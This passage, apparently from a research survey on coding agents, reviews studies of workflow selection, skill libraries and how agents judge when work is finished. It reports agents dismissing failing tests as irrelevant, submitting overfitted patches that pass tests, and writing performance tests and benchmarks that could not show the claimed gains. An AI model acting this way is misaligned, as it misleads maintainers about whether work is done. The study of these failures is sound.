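These results are a good reason to demand evidence before adding roles to a workflow, but they apply less to USEagent. The models were small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved repairing a repository. The short Python functions also left little room for improvement. No role in the code-generation workflow had the job of running the program, so the extra agents mostly added opinions on the same text, whereas USEagent's actions can produce new evidence, such as a failing test. The researchers also chose every workflow in advance, so the experiment measured the effect of the number of agents, not the value of letting an agent choose the workflow.

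### Learning to choose during a run

USEagent relies on a general language model to choose each step, while *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate policy to do this. EvoMAS divides a task into stages and, at each stage, assembles a new workflow from a pool of up to seven agents. These include a web searcher, a browser, an agent that refines earlier answers, and one that ends the current work early.

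Before a stage begins, the system updates a written summary of the objective, the current subtask, the results so far and any problems. The policy converts this summary into a vector *h* and compares it with a vector *e*ᵢ that describes each agent. The probability of drawing agent *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(cos(*h*, *e*ᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*h*, *e*ⱼ)/λ),

where a smaller λ concentrates the choice on the best matches. The policy draws agents until their combined probability reaches a threshold. It does this for up to three layers, and every agent passes its output to all the agents in the next layer. An evaluator then judges the result. If the subtask failed, the planner can try again with a note on what went wrong, or revise the list of subtasks after repeated failures. USEagent has no separate step of this kind to question its current approach.

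The training signal is whether the final answer was correct. If *U* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each run changes the policy's parameters Θ in the direction

*U* × Σₜ ∇Θ log *P*(*G*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *G*ₜ is the workflow chosen at stage *t* and *s*ₜ is the summary at that point. A successful run makes all of its choices more likely in similar situations. A failed run changes nothing, so the policy learns little from tasks that it almost never solves.

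Xu and colleagues report that EvoMAS averaged 65.0 on four sets of questions, compared with 34.8 for the best earlier systems that design a workflow automatically and then keep it. Two of the sets had only 10 questions each, and the percentages suggest that the others had 9 and 14. If so, EvoMAS answered 27 of the 43 questions correctly and the best earlier systems answered 14. On the set from Humanity's Last Exam, EvoMAS led by one question.

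Part of the lead may also come from better tools. With a smaller pool of four agents and no browser, EvoMAS averaged 45.0, or about 18 questions. In a separate experiment, the written summary improved results even when the workflow stayed the same, so a designer could use the summary without the learned policy.

None of the questions involved software projects. A learned policy might suit coding agents, since tests give a clear signal of success. But training would require many runs and could be expensive if each run cost several dollars on average, as in USEagent.

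### Training one model for several types of task

An agent that chooses its own workflow can only be as flexible as its model. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) examined what happens when the model has been trained mainly on one kind of work. They had language models invent 28 software projects, with tasks and tests, and collected 704 runs in which an agent worked on them. Of these, 280 involved building parts of a project, 213 fixing an issue, 183 writing a test that reproduces an issue, and 28 rebuilding a whole library.

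They used the runs to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and compared them with models that other groups had trained, mostly on repairs. The table shows the share of tasks that each of the larger models (32 billion parameters) solved.

| Training data | Training runs | Repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Test writing (SWT-Bench) | Library building (Commit0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
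| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| R2E-Gym | about 3,300 | 34.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| SWE-smith | about 5,000 | 40.2% | 13.8% | 7.5% |
| The mixed set | 704 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 10.4% |

Two of the three models trained on repairs became much worse at writing tests, even though they improved at repairs. Training may have taught them to follow a repair workflow whatever the task. The scores alone can't confirm this, so a researcher would have to check whether the failed runs edited the program instead of its tests, or wrote tests that didn't work. SWE-smith shows that training on repairs need not have this effect.

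Training on other tasks may even help with repairs. Among the smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, one trained only on the 213 issue-fixing runs solved 11.0% of repair tasks. Adding the 280 general runs did not change the score, but adding the test-writing and library runs as well raised it to 17.0%. The kind of training data probably mattered as well as the amount, because the general runs outnumbered the test-writing and library runs but produced no gain.

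Zhu and colleagues also suggest that their data succeeded because the model may have learned a habit of inspecting the project and checking its work, which is useful for any type of task. The runs were about twice as long as those in SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, and 42% of the agent's tool calls were shell commands, compared with about 27% in those datasets.

A workflow can come from a model's training data as well as from the harness. Removing the harness's fixed phases won't make the model flexible if it learned only one routine in training.

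### Does adapting the workflow beat a simple loop at equal cost?

None of these experiments answers that question. The comparison of USEagent and CodeActAgent comes closest, but it doesn't include CodeActAgent's cost. USEagent cost an average of $3.65 per task and solved 33.3% of tasks, which is about $11 per solved task. CodeActAgent solved 26.8%, so it would have been cheaper per solved task if it cost less than about $2.93 per attempt.

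Cost also depends on the type of task. USEagent spent an average of $2.20 on a repair and $7.66 on a method body, which took many rounds of editing and testing. Given its success rates, that is about $5 per solved repair and $128 per solved method body. Better decisions about when to give up on a method would have saved more money than a better order of steps.

If a simple loop costs less to run, the savings could go toward another attempt. CodeActAgent scored 44.1% with five tries, more than USEagent scored with one. In practice, however, an agent would have to choose among its patches without seeing the hidden tests.

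A fair experiment would run one model with the same tools and budget in three versions of a harness: one that follows a fixed workflow for each task type, one that chooses among large actions as USEagent does, and a plain loop. All three would receive the task type, so that a wrong guess about it could not affect the result. The tasks should include some where the usual order fails, such as a repair that starts from a misplaced patch or a report of a fault that no longer exists. The AutoCodeRover comparison suggests that the first two versions would score about the same on routine repairs. If adapting the workflow is worthwhile, the advantage should appear on the tasks where the first plan turns out to be wrong.

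## Do agents pick the right written procedure from a library?

A designer can also write down several procedures, called *skills*, and let the agent choose among them. The agent then only has to recognise which skill fits the task, whereas USEagent's Meta-Agent has to compose an order of steps each time. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, headed by a name and a short description. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference material. Anthropic introduced the format, and Codex and other harnesses now support it.

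### One selection, step by step

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei et al., 2026) describes how harnesses load skills. When a session starts, the harness puts only each skill's name and description into the model's context. The model uses these to decide whether a skill applies, and if it requests one, the harness loads the full instructions. This keeps long instructions out of the context until they are requested, but the model has to decide whether a skill applies before reading them.

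*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla et al., 2026) gives the example of a small web server that discards everything after the first line of a request. The agent has to make it read the headers that follow. The project contains four skills, which are written procedures. One, "Request header reading", is described as being for servers that need header values. The others cover testing, code quality and security. In a good run, the agent reads the four descriptions, loads the header skill, follows its steps and edits the server. The selection can fail in four ways.

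| Failure | How it would look in this example |
|---|---|
| Not retrieved | The library is too large to list in full, and the search that shortens it leaves out the header skill |
| Not loaded | The agent sees the description but starts editing without opening the skill |
| Loaded but not followed | The agent opens the skill and then skips some of its steps |
| Loaded and harmful | The steps assume a web framework that this server does not use, and the agent adds it |

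The final score may hide a missed skill, since a capable model can write header-reading code without help.

Choosing a skill can also determine what kind of task the agent takes on. If an issue says "parser crashes on empty input", a library might contain one skill for fixing bugs and another for writing regression tests, and both descriptions would match. The skill the agent loads would supply a workflow and probably also a criterion for when the task is finished.

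### What hand-picked skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help when people have already found the relevant ones. Each of its 87 tasks comes with one to seven skills, which offer expertise for a class of problems rather than the answer to a specific task. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the skills. With the skills, average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

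Skills added 11.6 points on the 16 software engineering tasks, compared with 28.8 on the natural science tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that models have already learned more of the relevant procedures in fields that their training covered well. A typical public skill would probably produce smaller gains than these, because the maintainers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

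Agents could not make up for missing procedures by writing their own. When three of the combinations wrote their own skills before each task, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some runs never opened the new skills, and others followed confidently worded but wrong instructions.

Li and colleagues also conclude that finding a skill is usually not the bottleneck. But their agents only had to notice a handful of skills that somebody had picked for the task.

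### Taking away the hand-picking

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed that help in stages, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table gives the success rates of two of the three models they tested.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
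| Hand-picked skills, with a free choice | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Hand-picked skills mixed with distractors | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five skills the agent retrieved from a collection that included the hand-picked ones | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five skills the agent retrieved after the researchers removed the hand-picked ones | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Skills raised Claude's score by 20 points at best. Letting Claude choose which skills to use reduced that gain by 4.2 points, and adding distractors reduced it by another 7.7, so more than half of the benefit disappeared while the right skills were still available. Having to retrieve skills and lacking a matching one removed another 5.1 points. Differences of two or three points could be chance, and Qwen did slightly better with distractors, but Claude's overall decline is much larger.

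The run records fit this account. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all of the hand-picked ones in 49% of runs. With distractors added, it did so in 31%. The agent had only five skills in total, so there were few distractors, but the researchers had found these distractors by searching for skills related to the task.

Retrieval left many of the right skills off the list from which the agent chose. A single search for descriptions similar to the task placed 47.0% of these hand-picked skills among its top five results. The best method found 65.5%. It let Claude write its own queries, inspect the results and search again, using the full text of the skills as well as their descriptions.

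Loading more skills did not guarantee better work. When free to choose, Kimi K2.5 loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude. Kimi solved 38.9% of tasks this way and 38.5% when it had to load every skill. Choosing its own skills did not measurably lower Kimi's score, so any further gain would have to come from how it used them.

Liu, Ji and colleagues also let agents attempt a task and then rewrite the retrieved skills to suit it. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the hand-picked skills were in the collection. It made no clear difference when they were absent, and it lowered Kimi's score from 33.5% to 26.7%. Rewriting can combine useful material from several skills, but it did little to supply material that none of them contained.

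### Why agents leave useful skills unopened

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 82 SkillsBench tasks, keeping each task's relevant skills installed and adding up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. As the library grew, the share of relevant skills that agents loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they loaded no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. When agents loaded a skill, it was usually relevant.

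When asked only to choose from the same long list, without doing the task, the models still picked 73.9% of the right skills. They had trouble when they had to choose skills and do the task at the same time. SWE-chat's README example showed a similar gap between understanding a request and acting on it.

To find the cause, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised the share of relevant skills loaded from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list was not the main problem. Masking the descriptions alone had nearly the same effect. They suggest that each description works like a conditional instruction that the model has to keep track of while it solves the task. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not examine their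 internal processing.

Reminding the agent to consider skills first helped less, raising the share to 44.6%. In one such run, the model GLM-5 planned to load three skills, opened only the first, and failed the task.

Agents did better when a model first chose up to five skills in a separate step and the agent then saw only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this step raised the share of tasks solved within three tries from 38.6% to 51.6%, which matched the result with no irrelevant skills.

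A fixed shortlist may omit a skill that becomes relevant only later. For example, if a stale bug report describes a parser crash that no longer occurs, a model that reads only the issue text would probably shortlist skills for repairs. The agent might need a different procedure once it finds that the crash is gone.

### Choosing among similar skills

Liu, Chen and Zhang excluded duplicates of the relevant skills, but real libraries often contain close alternatives. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of skills and their similarity. Each pool contained the skill or skills intended for a SkillsBench task, plus random, similar or dissimilar distractors. The table gives averages for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI and GPT-5.4 in Codex. *Precision* is the share of the chosen or opened skills that were intended for the task.

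| Distractors | Pool size | Precision when only choosing | Precision during the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 78.1% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
| Random | 100 | 69.8% | 4.4% | 41.9% |
| Similar | 5 | 53.1% | 34.5% | 41.7% |
| Similar | 100 | 43.7% | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Dissimilar | 5 | 78.9% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Dissimilar | 100 | 77.8% | 1.7% | 36.4% |

When agents only had to choose a procedure, their precision was lower with four or fewer similar distractors than with almost a hundred random ones.

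During the task, precision fell sharply in every large pool because the agents opened many unintended skills, though they still opened more than half of the intended ones. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, by contrast, agents opened too few skills. The two studies used different models and harnesses. Jiang and colleagues also placed the skills as files in the agent's environment, so some agents may have opened them just to browse.

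Success hardly changed as precision fell. Jiang and colleagues conclude that using the exact intended skill doesn't guarantee success, and that it isn't necessary either, since a related skill can contain the steps an agent needs. Success may also have stayed stable because skills made little difference to these tasks.

These results show that whether an agent opened a skill is not a reliable measure of whether it chose the right one. *SkillCoach* (2026) also notes that an agent may load a skill but miss the required one or add irrelevant ones. It therefore also tests requests for which no skill applies.

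Training may help agents ignore irrelevant skills. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trained a model to decide whether a skill was worth loading. After the researchers added 50 irrelevant skills to a list of 18, the model made 263 skill calls, none of them to the added skills. Its success rate still fell from 24.2% to 21.4%. The tasks involved calling predefined functions rather than developing software.

### Would the agent choose the same skill again?

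An agent that loads the right skill once may not do so the next time. Lee and colleagues designed Skill Roulette to measure this by repeating runs with identical inputs and counting how often the agent loads the relevant skill. Their paper is a registered report, a study plan published before data collection, so it contains no rates yet.

The plan calls for 20,400 runs with two models in four harnesses. Before the main experiment, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must load each clearly matching skill in 60 out of 60 runs. An agent with a true rate of 95% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Most later conditions have only ten runs each. Two such conditions must differ by at least 40 percentage points to be statistically different, so the study could miss smaller effects.

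Unreliable selection would matter most in workflows that need several skills. Suppose a workflow needs four skills, and an agent loads each one independently with probability *p* and cannot recover from a miss. It then loads all four with probability *p*⁴, which is about 13% when *p* = 0.6.

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) measured how often eight models loaded the relevant skill in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on 177 tasks with one relevant skill each. GPT-5.5 loaded it in 97% of runs in both harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro loaded it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, so the harness can matter as much as the model. Because these rates were measured across different tasks rather than repeated runs of the same task, they don't show whether an agent with a 65% rate always loads some skills and never loads others, or makes a different choice each time.

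In the same experiment, Han and colleagues measured how closely agents follow a skill after loading it. They scored only requirements that an agent could not infer from the request or general good practice, and gave each a weight. The best combinations of model and harness met about 64% of these requirements, and the worst met 30%. An agent can therefore choose the right skill and still omit much of its procedure.

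### When a matching skill makes the work worse

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) chose the skill for the agent. Their benchmark, WebDev-Skills-Bench, combines 31 public skills with 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks in a fixed order. They found 117 pairs in which the skill covered the project's main technology, and put the skill's full text into the prompt. The agents had two attempts at each task.

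The matched skill lowered average success for all four models, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, and raised token use by 72% to 394%. The smallest drop, for GPT-5.1, could be due to chance. Token use rose most for DeepSeek, partly because many of its runs without a skill failed early and used few tokens. Depending on the model, skills helped in only 17% to 36% of the pairs.

To separate the effect of the text's length from that of its content, Yang and Fan also tested an irrelevant skill of about the same length. With *C*₀, *C*₁ and *C*₂ as the success rates with no skill, the matched skill and the irrelevant skill,

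*C*₁ − *C*₀ = (*C*₂ − *C*₀) + (*C*₁ − *C*₂).

The first term on the right is the effect of length, and the second is the effect of content.

| Model | Total change | Effect of length | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Most of the loss for Sonnet and Qwen came from the extra text. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, more of the loss seems to have come from the advice itself, although this effect is small.

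Advice on the right topic can hurt performance when the model already knows what to do. The clearest losses were 4.0 to 10.7 points, on easy tasks. Yang and Fan suggest that a skill can commit the model to choices such as button text or page layout, so it repeats them on its second attempt when it should try something else.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tests public software engineering skills on real repositories. It found that harmful skills led agents to follow a built-in template instead of the task's explicit instructions, which lowered scores by up to 17.0 points. The few helpful skills raised scores by up to 17.7 points by supplying steps that the agent would otherwise have left out.

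A procedure also has to suit the agent that carries it out. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same SkillsBench skills with nine combinations of model and harness. On 36.78% of the tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. In the run records, some agents struggled to carry out or adapt a procedure that worked for others.

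In Yang and Fan's experiment, a skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another. One database skill raised Sonnet's success rate on a project by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 points each. Some of this difference is probably noise, since each result comes from three runs.

Ranking skills by topic can therefore miss the most useful one. Cheng and colleagues compared alternative skills for 23 tasks and found that a lower-ranked candidate beat the top one in 23.19% of cases. Ranking skills by how well they supported the operations a task required raised the success rate of the first choice by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. That is only slightly more than one extra task out of 23, but the approach fits the other evidence. An agent cannot tell from a description such as "for React projects" which missing step the skill would supply.

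SkillsBench and WebDev-Skills-Bench report different average effects of skills, partly because they test different things. SkillsBench favours tasks that call for specialist procedures, and its agents can leave a skill unopened. WebDev-Skills-Bench gives agents general advice about popular web technologies, with no way to decline it, and uses older models.

### How much of the evidence concerns software?

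Most of the experiments in which agents chose for themselves drew on SkillsBench, where software engineering is a minority of the tasks.

| Benchmark or study | Software work | Who chose the skill |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 16 of 87 tasks | People supplied a few, and the agent decided whether to load them |
| In the wild | Some SkillsBench tasks, and programming among 89 extra terminal tasks | The agent, except under forced loading |
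| Lost in Implicit Routing | Some of 82 SkillsBench tasks | The agent, or a separate selection step |
| Skill-Use | Software development, among nine domains | The agent |
| SWE-Skills-Bench | All tasks | The researchers |
| WebDev-Skills-Bench | All tasks, in web development | The researchers |
| Skill Roulette | All tasks, on one small server | The agent, with results still to come |
| SkillBuffBench | None | People in one condition and the agent in another, with results still to come |

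SkillBuffBench will compare agents given no skills, agents given hand-picked skills and agents that choose freely from an installed library, so it should show how much of the benefit of skills agents lose by choosing for themselves. But its four current tasks are in materials science and biology. The two completed benchmarks with only software tasks gave agents the skill in advance, so they measure only how much skills help when agents don't have to find them.

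Two planned conditions in Skill Roulette come closer to testing how agents identify a task. In one, Lee and colleagues will delete the instruction from the header task and leave only the symptom, much like a bare report of a parser crash. In the other, they will give the agent a skill for running tests or updating documentation when the user has asked for neither, and check whether it does the extra work anyway.

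## What counts as finished, and can the agent check it?

A prompt or skill can set a condition for finishing, but the agent still has to check whether its work meets that condition. How much it can check depends on the type of task, and often it can observe only part of what a benchmark's scorer or a project's maintainer will judge.

### What the agent can observe for each task type

| Task type | When the work is finished | What the agent can observe | What only the scorer has |
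|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The fault is gone and everything else still works | Whether the fault still occurs, and whether the project's existing tests pass | Hidden tests for the behaviour the maintainers chose |
| Test writing | The tests run the relevant code and catch faults in it | Whether the tests pass on the current code, and which lines they run | The human fix, the lines it changed, and any faulty versions the tests must reject |
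| Refactoring | The structure has changed as requested and the behaviour has not | Whether the old and new code give the same results | Hidden tests on other inputs |
| Performance | The program is measurably faster and its results are the same | The running time of both versions | The workload and the required gain |
| Explanation | The answer is correct and complete | The code, and what the program does when it runs | The rubric |

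Refactoring and performance work are the easiest to check because the agent has the original program to compare against. The agent can run the old and new code on the same inputs and look for differences.

An agent repairing a bug has no correct program to compare its work against, so it still has to infer the intended behavior, such as what a parser should do instead of crashing. When the task is to explain code, the agent can test individual claims by running the program, but it can't run a command to find out whether the explanation left something out.

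An agent writing a regression test for a reported fault cannot see which lines the human fix will change, but an agent writing tests for an existing method can measure how many lines they run. Coverage is a useful end-criterion only if the agent measures it. USEbench's method-testing tasks required full coverage of a visible method, yet both USEagent and CodeActAgent failed most of them. None of USEagent's actions was designed to measure coverage, although CodeActAgent could have run a coverage tool from the shell. In some of USEagent's failures, Applis and colleagues found one test of normal input followed by tests of error cases, which left part of the method unrun.

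Even full coverage doesn't show that the tests would catch a fault. OmniCode checks this by running the tests against plausible but wrong fixes. An agent could similarly plant a fault in the method, such as a reversed comparison, and check that a test fails. Applis and colleagues list this technique, called mutation testing, among the abilities designers could add to USEagent.

### Ending too early and going on too long

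Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define two errors in deciding when to stop. *Premature termination* means stopping before the task is complete. *Termination miss* means continuing after it is complete. Their system, AgentScope, searches the record of a run for these and eight other kinds of failure, so each needs a formal condition. A run ends prematurely if

¬goalMet(*output*ₗₐₛₜ, endReq(*H*)).

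Here *H* is the full record of the run, and endReq extracts the stated requirements for finishing from it. A language model then judges whether the last output meets them, which is the function goalMet. A termination miss occurs if the record contains a final output *n* for which

|*N*ₚₒₛₜ| > 0 and continued(*n*, *N*ₚₒₛₜ),

where *N*ₚₒₛₜ is the set of the agent's steps after that output. The function continued is true if those steps include more reasoning or tool calls.

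Both conditions are narrower than the plain definitions. The requirements for finishing come from the record, so a patch that stops the parser from crashing could satisfy a request to fix the crash and still fail the hidden tests. An agent that finished with that patch would have stopped too early by the plain definition, but not by the formal condition.

The formal definition of a termination miss counts from the agent's final output rather than its first correct patch. If an agent has a correct patch at step 20 but keeps editing until step 60 before it reports, that doesn't count as a termination miss, even though the agent worked long after the task was complete. In the Codex loop, the turn ends as soon as the model sends a message without a tool call, so a termination miss could hardly occur within a turn.

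Recognising these errors afterwards is also difficult. Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 runs in which they had inserted failures of all ten kinds. With GPT-5.1 as the judge and no access to the correct solution, AgentScope identified the right kind of failure in 45.9% of runs and the exact step in 31.4%. A simpler method, which gave the model the whole record at once, identified the right kind in 18.2%.

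### Failing tests ignored and passing tests trusted

On partial-fix tasks, USEagent sometimes stopped too early, while relevant tests were still failing, because its Meta-Agent dismissed the failures as irrelevant. Applis and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They suggest that a different prompt could prevent it, but the change would lengthen runs and might cause overfitting on other tasks.

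A real project may contain tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the task, so an agent can't just wait for every test to pass. Running the tests before the first edit gives the agent results to compare against later. If a test passed before the edits and fails afterward, the agent's change is the likely cause. A test that failed from the start may be unrelated to the task, or it may be detecting the fault the agent has to repair, so the agent still has to read the failure message.

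A patch can also pass the tests without meeting the real requirement, as the USEagent repairs did. Across all task types, Applis and colleagues inspected 218 accepted solutions by hand and judged 23 of them (10.5%) to be overfitted in this way. Such patches usually added a condition that returned a value early. An early return can also be the right way to handle an unusual input, so the researchers judged these patches by their similarity to the developers' own.

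Another 33 solutions worked but were unlikely to be acceptable to the developers. One added a new vector library to xarray, which is itself a library for working with arrays. Together, these two groups make up about a quarter of the solutions inspected. All of them had passed the scorer's tests, which the agent never saw, so even hidden tests are an imperfect check that the work is finished.

### Do agents catch their own bugs?

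A patch can meet the stated requirements and still introduce a new defect. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents avoid such defects. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the second pull request repaired a defect that the first had introduced.

In one case, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognises a virtual environment, a separate installation of Python for one project. The new code looked for a standard marker file. The change passed review, but environments made with the package manager conda lacked that file. Users reported 23 days later that Pytest was collecting tests from installed packages.

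The agent receives the project as it stood before the first change, with a description of that change only. The scorer then runs two sets of hidden tests, one for the requested change and one for the later defect. Patel and colleagues confirmed that the defect existed after the first change by checking that the second set of tests failed on the developers' original version.

Eleven models solved the requested task in 60.7% of cases on average, but solved it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did best on this combined measure, at 24.5%. Agents did worse when the defect silently produced a wrong result (12.5%) than when it raised an error (18.5%), which is consistent with agents relying on visible signs of failure.

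The agents could usually repair the defects once they knew about them. Five of the models received a description of the defect and the code that contained it, and they fixed it in 91.2% of cases. They had avoided it in only 19.9% of cases while solving the original task. Repair is easier because it involves only the defect, but the gap is so large that this alone probably doesn't explain it.

Patel and colleagues also tried to make agents look beyond the stated task. In a proactive prompt, they told agents to consider edge cases and missing details from the start. In a self-review, the agent inspected its submitted patch and repaired any problems it found. The table gives the share of tasks solved, then the share solved without the later defect.

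| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 84.4% / 18.4% | 77.8% / 24.5% | 59.9% / 17.0% |
| Proactive prompt | 82.5% / 31.6% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 44.8% / 13.7% |
| Self-review | 69.8% / 24.1% | 68.4% / 35.8% | 57.1% / 18.4% |
| Both | 70.3% / 32.5% | 64.6% / 35.8% | 42.5% / 14.2% |

With self-review, Opus 5 solved 24 more tasks without the defect, and the share of its solved tasks without the defect rose from 32% to 52%. But it solved 20 fewer tasks overall, so self-review also broke some patches that had already met the original requirements. Sonnet 5 gained almost nothing from self-review and became much worse at the main task with the proactive prompt.

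In a fix for the web library aiohttp, the proactive prompt led Opus 5 to anticipate the later defect, but its extra cleanup changes made the original task's tests fail. The benchmark doesn't penalize unnecessary defensive code if the tests pass, so some over-editing may not show up in the combined scores.

These percentages do not show how often agents introduce bugs in ordinary work, because Patel and colleagues selected only changes in which a human developer had made a mistake that reviewers missed. A median of 88 days passed between the two pull requests, and the original developers would have scored zero on the combined measure. The results do show that an agent's success on the stated task is weak evidence that its patch is free of such defects.

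### Performance fixes

Ordinary tests are especially poor evidence that a performance fix works, because a slow program and a fast one can give the same output. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had proposed in public repositories up to October 2025. The agents changed at least one test in 37% of the fixes but included a performance test or benchmark in only 11%.

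To find out whether accepted fixes worked, the researchers rebuilt 30 merged ones. They ran the old and new code 12 times each at three workload sizes and judged the result on the largest. A fix met their delivery criterion if three conditions held:

- The median cost, such as running time, fell by at least 5%.
- The difference was statistically significant and not negligible in size.
- Where the pull request claimed a specific gain, the measured gain was consistent with it.

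Of the 30 fixes, 18 met the criterion. Three were faster but fell short of the claimed gain, six showed no gain of at least 5%, and three were slower than the original.

The tests that came with the fixes would rarely have revealed this. Qi and colleagues could run the tests for 28 of the fixes on the old code, and in 17 cases they passed there too, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement. In one project, the agent's new test allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix, so the code could have become more than 2,000 times slower and still passed.

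A performance fix must also leave the program's results unchanged, as a refactoring must. Qi and colleagues generated tests for the changed lines and compared the program's outputs before and after each fix. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a change in behaviour that the pull request did not mention. One agent had replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a binary search, which requires the keys to be in order. The new search could miss keys that a user had inserted in descending order.

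An agent could run both kinds of comparison without help, since it has the old code, but it has to measure correctly. The binary search was 4.8 times faster on 600 keys and 9% slower on the four keys in the agent's own test, so whether it looked like an improvement depended on the workload. For one fix that maintainers rejected, the "before" and "after" measurements both came from the same version of the code. Qi and colleagues compared the actual old and new versions and found that the new one was 57 times slower.

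Some evidence suggests that agents do better when they measure the results of their work. Qi and colleagues cite an experiment by Garg and colleagues in which an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs rose from 3% to 20% when it benchmarked its own fixes.

The failure rate may be higher than it would be for performance fixes in general, because the 30 merged fixes were not a random sample. The researchers needed changes they could build and run in isolation, which favoured small fixes whose gains disappear easily.

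### Criteria stricter than tests

Maintainers also reject code that works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that takes this into account. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build its original 150 tasks and wrote a rubric for each. Some rubric items are blockers, meaning a maintainer would not merge a patch that failed them. The others concern quality, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted share of the points.

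The rubrics cover whether the patch solves the problem, breaks anything, and passes the project's build and style checks. They also cover the quality of the agent's tests, the scope of the change, and whether it follows the project's coding conventions. The scorer checks the agent's tests by running them on the original code, where they must fail.

One task required every warning in a project to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was correct because the function also wrote to the error stream. The patch still failed a blocker, because if a maintainer later redirected the function's output, the remaining lines would still go to the error stream. A test of the program's current output would not have caught this problem.

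Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, made the requirements stricter and the tasks larger. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On the previous version, the same models had scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%. The larger tasks may explain part of the drop. These figures are average rubric scores, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reported the share of passing patches separately for version 1.1.

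Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. Its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9% on the new version.

An agent that stops when the tests pass would leave much of such a rubric unchecked. It can check some of the remaining items, because the prompts in the original benchmark included the project's testing and style guidelines. It can run the style checks, look through its patch for unrelated changes, and run its new tests on the original code. Other items depend on a maintainer's judgement, which the agent can only infer from neighbouring code.

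### Tests as the first check

Despite these weaknesses, tests are usually the cheapest check that an agent can run unaided. In USEagent, editing code cost more than any other action, including running tests. Running a test also doesn't change the patch, whereas Opus 5's self-reviews broke some correct patches. Lu and colleagues themselves prefer ordinary tests wherever a program can decide the answer, and use a language model for qualities such as readability.

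If a relevant test fails because of the patch, the work is almost certainly unfinished, but a pass rules out only the faults that the test can detect. It is therefore better to treat passing tests as necessary but not sufficient for most code changes. The exception is a regression test for a fault that has not been repaired, which should still fail when the agent stops.

An agent can learn more from a new test by running it on both the old and new code, which takes little extra work. For a repair, the test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. This comparison would have revealed that the tests submitted with 17 of the performance fixes also passed without the improvement. For a refactoring, the results should match on both versions, and the agent can generate more inputs if the project has few tests. An explanation can't be checked this way, so the agent has to compare its answer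 with the question and check each claim.

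## How long do agents keep working after the patch is correct?

Agents rarely stop as soon as tests pass. When they solve a repair task, they usually have a correct patch well before they stop, and they spend most of the remaining steps checking it. The final score doesn't reflect this, because an agent gets the same credit whether it submits the patch immediately or 40 steps later.

### Measuring termination lag

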